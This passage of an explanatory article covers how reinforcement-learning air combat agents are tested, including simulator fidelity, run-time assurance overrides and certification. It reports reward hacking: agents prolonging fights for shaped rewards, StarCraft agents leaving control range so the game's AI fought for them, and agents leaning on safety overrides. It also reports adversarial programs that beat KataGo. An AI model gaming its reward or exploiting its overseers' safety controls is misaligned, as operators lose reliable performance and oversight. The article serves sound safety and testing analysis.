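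Newer agents still learn from shaped rewards. The agents in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) fight beyond visual range. They earn 1,000 points for a victory and lose 1,000 for a defeat, and they earn further rewards during the fight for pointing at the opponent from a useful distance. If those rewards came to 1 point per step, 1,000 steps would earn as much as a victory, and an agent might learn to prolong the fight.

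One remedy is to reward progress instead of position. In *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026), a simulated drone has to reach a target, and at each step it earns λ times the distance it has gained. Over a whole flight, all the intermediate distances cancel, leaving:

λ(d₀ − d_T)

Here d₀ is the drone's first distance from the target and d_T its last. A drone that approaches, retreats and approaches again earns nothing extra. (The cancellation is exact only without a discount factor.)

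The basic check is to record real results, such as wins, separately from the reward. Developers can also search for reward hacking automatically. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) analysed 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. Its countermeasures reduced the frequency of reward hacking by up to 54.6 percent in controlled conditions, so nearly half remained even in the best case.

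Recording wins can't expose a fault in the simulator's own scoring, because an agent that exploits the fault wins more fights as well.

### Costs that nobody put in the simulator

An agent has no incentive to protect something if its training doesn't penalize losing it. Falco's near misses are the clearest example. The over-aggressive approaches by Shield AI's agent and the negative-g turn in Have Remy may be other examples.

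Adding a penalty may only shift an unwanted behavior from one control surface to another. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes simulated interceptors whose early policies continuously swung the elevator, which controls pitch, up to its limits. A later policy, trained with a stricter penalty for flying at a steep angle to the airflow, swung the rudder instead. On a real aircraft, this would wear out the actuators that move the control surfaces, but a simulator can easily leave out that wear.

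To test a suspect habit, developers can add a small penalty for it, retrain the agent and compare the results. Suppose an agent evades 80 percent of missiles while making negative-g turns. If the retrained agent stops making those turns and still evades 80 percent, the turns had no tactical value. If the rate falls to 60 percent, the turns were useful, and someone has to decide whether a crew should tolerate them.

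This works only for problems that somebody has noticed. Pilots on board notice nausea and near misses, but they are less likely to notice that a manoeuvre shortens the airframe's life or would fly the aircraft into the target's debris if the gun were real.

### Errors in the flight model

Small simulator errors matter when an agent has to aim a gun with a narrow cone. If a jet turns at 20 degrees per second in the simulator and 2 percent more slowly in the air, its nose is one degree behind after 2.5 seconds. That is enough to put a centred target outside the AlphaDogfight gun's cone. An agent that observes the error can correct for it, so most errors of this size only reduce accuracy somewhat. An error is more serious if the agent wins because of it, for example by relying on a turn that the real jet can't complete.

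Engineers can feed the commands from a real flight into the simulator and compare the simulated flight path with the real one. But this only tests the simulator at speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres that somebody has flown. Training may push an agent towards manoeuvres outside that range, where the simulator is least reliable.

### Why fights beyond visual range raise the stakes

At long range, much more of a simulated fight's result depends on models of the radar, the jamming and the missile, which determine whether a shot hits. *BVR Sim* (2026), which presents an open simulator for such fights, describes the decisions in them as "discrete, delayed, and often irreversible". A pilot can't take back a missile and may have to wait a minute to learn whether it hit.

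For example, many fighter radars filter out objects that approach no faster than the ground does, since hills would otherwise clutter the display, so an aircraft can sometimes disappear by turning side-on to the radar. Suppose the simulated radar loses any aircraft that contributes less than 100 knots to the closing speed, but the real radar's threshold is 50 knots. An aircraft flying at 500 knots disappears from the simulated radar within 11.5 degrees of side-on, but from the real one only within 5.7 degrees. An agent that learned to evade the simulated radar by turning to within 10 degrees of side-on would still be visible to the real one.

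Errors also multiply. Suppose a simulated shot succeeds only if the radar keeps its track (90 percent likely), the missile resists jamming (80 percent) and the missile can reach the target (70 percent), so it succeeds about half the time. If each real probability is nine-tenths of the simulated one, a real shot succeeds 37 percent of the time, and an agent trained in the simulator would shoot too readily.

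Live flights can check part of this. A test jet can measure how well its own radar tracks a friendly aircraft that turns side-on. It can't measure an enemy's radar, and testers don't fire live missiles at crewed jets to see whether the jets escape. Combat also supplies very little data. *Ready, Fire, Aim* (Browne, Harp and colleagues, 2025), an article by four Air Force officers, dates the last two documented US air-to-air kills of crewed fighters to 1999 and 2017.

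Developers can run an agent against several radar and missile models built by different teams. A tactic that works against only one model probably exploits a quirk of that model. However, if every team started from the same wrong intelligence estimate, all the models would contain the same error, and a tactic that exploited it would work against all of them. Public accounts of the flights describe no agent that exploited a missile model, but the flights were unlikely to reveal one.

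### How a weak program beat a superhuman Go player

The training opponents are also part of the simulator. An agent may win because they all share a weakness, or it may have a weakness of its own that none of them attacks. The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, which had learned by self-play and was then the strongest publicly available Go program. They froze a copy of KataGo and trained another program solely to beat it. The attacking program had access to the network's output for any position, but not to the numbers inside the network. Trained with less than 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo, it won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

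The attacker lost to amateur Go players, but it beat KataGo by tricking the program into letting it capture a large ring of stones. It still won 72 percent of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. The trick also worked on other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences, training new attackers against each.

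| Defence | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training KataGo on examples of the ring attack | 512 | 91 percent, with a different trick |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81 percent |
| Building a program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78 percent |

The defences helped. After the nine rounds, the new attacker's win rate fell to 4 percent when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, although a different attacker still won 42 percent of games at 65,536. Defending against any known attack also took few resources. But none of the defences stopped a determined search for new attacks, and most of the successful ones were variations on the same ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness, because an agent that plays only copies of itself has little reason to explore strange positions.

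Air combat agents may share this weakness. Wang and colleagues note that earlier researchers used similar attacks against simulated robots, so the problem isn't confined to board games. Pope and colleagues found that their policies' performance depended on the opponent and the starting position, and that no single policy was best everywhere. Banger looked for a weakness himself by taking Falco down towards the hard deck. But the published work on Falco and the X-62A agents describes no attacker trained to beat them, so the risk to them is an inference.

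An enemy would need something to practise against. It might recover a neural network from a drone it shot down, or build a similar agent and hope that an attack that beats it also works against the real one, as attacks did between Go programs.

Developers can look for exploitable weaknesses by training an attacker themselves before an opponent does. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster method, MADRID, which searches directly for situations in which an agent makes mistakes. The agent may still have a weakness even if the search finds nothing. An attacker trained in a simulator can use only what the simulator contains, so it will never find a way to deceive a sensor that nobody modelled.

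### How run-time assurance prevents a crash

Run-time assurance is a separate, simpler system that watches a learned controller in flight and overrides it when it nears a safety limit. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes one planned for a proposed test in which a neural network would fly the X-62A or a Learjet into formation with another aircraft. The system would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside its test area. The test aircraft's own safety trips would back it up, followed by a safety pilot.

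The override has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit. Suppose the lowest permitted altitude is 10,000 feet. A jet descending at v feet per second needs t seconds to begin its recovery, and can then accelerate upwards at a. Before levelling out, it loses this much height:

vt + v²/2a

At 300 feet per second, with a one-second delay and an upward acceleration of 60 feet per second squared (almost 2 g), the jet loses 300 + 750 = 1,050 feet. If the system checks ten times a second, a dive might go like this:

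1. The jet is at 11,100 feet, and the agent commands it to keep diving.
2. The system predicts that the jet will be at 11,070 feet at the next check. A recovery from there would level out at 10,020 feet, so the command goes through.
3. At 11,070 feet, the agent again commands a dive. The next predicted height is 11,040 feet, and a recovery from there would level out at 9,990. The system blocks the command.
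4. A backup controller rolls the wings level and pulls up, and the jet levels out at 10,020 feet.
5. The agent regains control once its commands pass the check. In a "latched" design, it has to wait longer, perhaps until the jet has climbed above 12,000 feet.

Hobbs and colleagues preferred a filter that changes an unsafe command as little as possible. For example, a filter could limit the jet's descent each second to a tenth of its height above the floor. The jet could descend at up to 300 feet per second when it was 3,000 feet above the floor, but at only 50 feet per second when it was 500 feet above it. The filter would leave any command within this limit unchanged and replace any other with the closest permitted one.

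Both designs depend on accurate measurements and a good flight model. If the altimeter reads 100 feet too high in the worked example, the jet levels out at 9,920 feet. If the jet can manage an acceleration of only 45 feet per second squared, it loses 1,300 feet and levels out at 9,770. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a filter using the same corrupted data as the controller can fail along with it. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) adds that existing designs are often too cautious, yet could in principle still let the aircraft break a limit.

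These checks don't measure whether the agent is fighting well. An agent that flies straight and level at 15,000 feet in front of an enemy's gun passes every altitude check, as does one that relies on an unrealistic radar to stay hidden. A separation rule would have blocked Falco's head-on attack for coming too close, whether or not real bullets would have hit. The override could also help an opponent, who might dive towards the altitude floor knowing when the agent would have to pull up.

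### When the agent leans on the override

If the override is active during training, an unsafe command may have no bad consequences, so the agent may never learn to avoid it. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a simulated spacecraft, then tested them with the override on and off. The table gives the docking results for one type of override and one learning algorithm.

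| Task and training | Success with override on | Success with override off |
|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions, no penalty for triggering the override | 92 percent | 34 percent |
| Docking in two dimensions, small penalty | 73 percent | 46 percent |
| Docking in three dimensions, no penalty | 50 percent | 44 percent |
| Docking in three dimensions, small penalty | 89 percent | 92 percent |

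Agents penalised for triggering the override were less likely to become dependent on it, but some still did. Agents with identical settings also differed by chance, so developers have to test each agent separately.

An agent can learn to trigger its backup controller because the backup earns it reward. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researcher Jakob Foerster recalls training agents to command small armies in StarCraft II. The rewards rose as expected, but the agents had learned to run their units out of the area where they could control them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought competently on their behalf. A dogfighting agent with a skilful backup controller could likewise learn to dive at the altitude floor so that the backup would take over.

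Some researchers see little harm in training an agent with a safety filter that can override it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, training this way doesn't reduce the agent's final performance. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) keeps the filter on in both training and use, so that the agent learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. Relying on the filter then does little harm, as long as it is always present and works properly. Relying on the X-62A's safety trips is riskier, because they disconnect the agent altogether.

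Developers can detect dependence on the override by switching it off in simulation and seeing how much the agent's performance drops. They can also log what the agent commanded alongside what the aircraft did, as *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) recommends, because frequent corrections can hide an unsafe policy. Neither check will reveal a dependence that appears only in untested situations.

### New faults from retraining

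Retraining an agent to fix one problem can break something that used to work. In 100 fights against the conservative shooter, for example, version 9b of PHANG-MAN won 62, lost 26 and drew 12. Version 10 also lost 26, but it won only 38 and drew 36. This change is too large to attribute to chance. Version 10 had become much worse at finishing a fight, which a test that counted only losses would have missed.

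Teams usually check each new version of an agent by running it through the same set of fights. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in win rate from 90 to 85 percent, a team needs about 700 fights with each version. A simulator can run those quickly, but testing in the air would take nearly 60 flights per version, even at a dozen fights per flight. The team therefore has to look for most new faults in the simulator, which may have caused some of them.

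A fixed set of tests also becomes less reliable as developers use it to choose between versions. Lockheed Martin submitted version 9b because it scored best in its 300 test fights, so part of its lead was probably luck. The team added random changes to the contest's starting positions to keep later versions from adapting too closely to them. Developers may also be tempted to raise the threshold for safety alarms so that a new version triggers fewer. *Who Improves the Robot?* points out that this can conceal declining safety.

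### Certification and weapons policy

At the April 2024 briefing on the X-62A dogfights, James Valpiani of the Test Pilot School said there was no pathway to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning, Breaking Defense reported. Part of the difficulty is that the machine's reasoning can be opaque. Testing alone can't make up for that, because traditional methods might require hundreds of billions of hours of it, according to Hobbs and colleagues. A thousand aircraft flying nonstop would take more than 11,000 years to complete 100 billion hours.

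It might be more practical to certify the safety filter that overrides the network and treat the network itself as untrusted. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) cites research that connects safety filters with airworthiness certification, and notes that some guarantees for these filters assume complete data and a correct model. Certifying the filter could establish that the aircraft stays within its limits, but would not evaluate the agent's tactics.

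Since Valpiani's briefing, agents have also flown the VENOM F-16s, although the certification problem remains unsolved. DARPA describes these flights as experiments and mentions no certificate for the agent.

Weapons must also comply with Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but the version issued in January 2023 requires developers to verify the hardware and software and to test the system in realistic conditions, including against adversaries who adapt. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. If machine learning later changes how the system operates, the system must be tested again.

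The directive therefore covers both unfamiliar opponents and faults from retraining, but it doesn't specify how many opponents an agent should face or how an attacker should look for its weaknesses. Engineers can update learned agents within hours, which is one of their main attractions, but the retesting rule would remove that advantage for a weapon unless testers worked almost as fast.

### The case for optimism

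Developers can now fix some faults within hours of a flight. They can then copy the repaired policy to every aircraft. Each flight also supplies data for improving the simulator. Even the Go research is somewhat encouraging, since training against any known attack took little compute.

Test teams can also increase the danger gradually. Hobbs and colleagues proposed flying first against a computer-generated aircraft, then one flown by a person in a ground simulator, and finally a real jet. This can expose faults in the data link or software before a second crew is at risk. Shield AI's engineers found that pilots on board add judgement that no reward function captures.

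These are good reasons to expect fewer faults in how agents handle an aircraft, but weaker reasons to trust tactics that depend on missiles or an enemy's behaviour, because test flights can't include a real enemy. The uncrewed aircraft that the Air Force wants to build also won't have the pilots aboard.

### The sceptical case in *Æther*

Browne and colleagues, writing in the Air Force journal *Æther*, argue that the service is moving too quickly towards autonomous combat aircraft. They say that AI systems can't reliably make sense of a confused battle, that developers lack data from real combat, and that enemies can fool the systems with simple tricks. The four officers call these problems close to insurmountable.

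On perception, they point out that the AlphaDogfight agents had perfect information and that the X-62A's opponent shared its position. They also found an error in an Air Force press release, which said that nobody on board touched the controls at any point during Frank Kendall's test flight. The AI flew only parts of the flight, and could not take off, set up the fight or land. The Air Force changed the release after they asked about it. They quote Kendall as saying that the AI had "roughly an even fight" with an experienced pilot, a more modest claim than the report that some versions were already beating human pilots.

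The Gripen E flights and the X-62A's infrared intercepts partly answer this criticism, because the agents used real sensor data. Neither test involved a dogfight or an enemy trying to deceive the sensors, so the criticism still applies to those harder cases.

Their argument about data is stronger. Simulated data can include only what its developers know about, and real combat will contain things that nobody predicted. They cite a warning about moving systems to new settings, a breast cancer detection program whose accuracy fell from 93 to 70 percent at a different hospital. The comparison is imperfect, since an agent can practise in thousands of varied simulators, but all of the checks above can also miss what nobody predicted.

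The article cites the Go research to show how easily an enemy might fool an AI, but it wrongly reports that amateurs beat KataGo in more than 97 percent of games. A specially trained program did so. The research still supports the article's point, because human experts later learned the same trick. The article's claim that self-driving cars had not yet been successfully deployed is harder to defend, because Waymo was already carrying paying passengers without a driver when the article appeared.

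The officers' evidence shows that the problems are serious, but not that they are insurmountable. They want autonomous aircraft to stay in research and testing until they have performed well with realistic sensors, limited data and opponents who try to defeat them. Until then, they want the Air Force to buy only enough early drones to run those experiments and to keep investing in crewed fighters. A small fleet would be enough to test whether the officers' diagnosis is too pessimistic.
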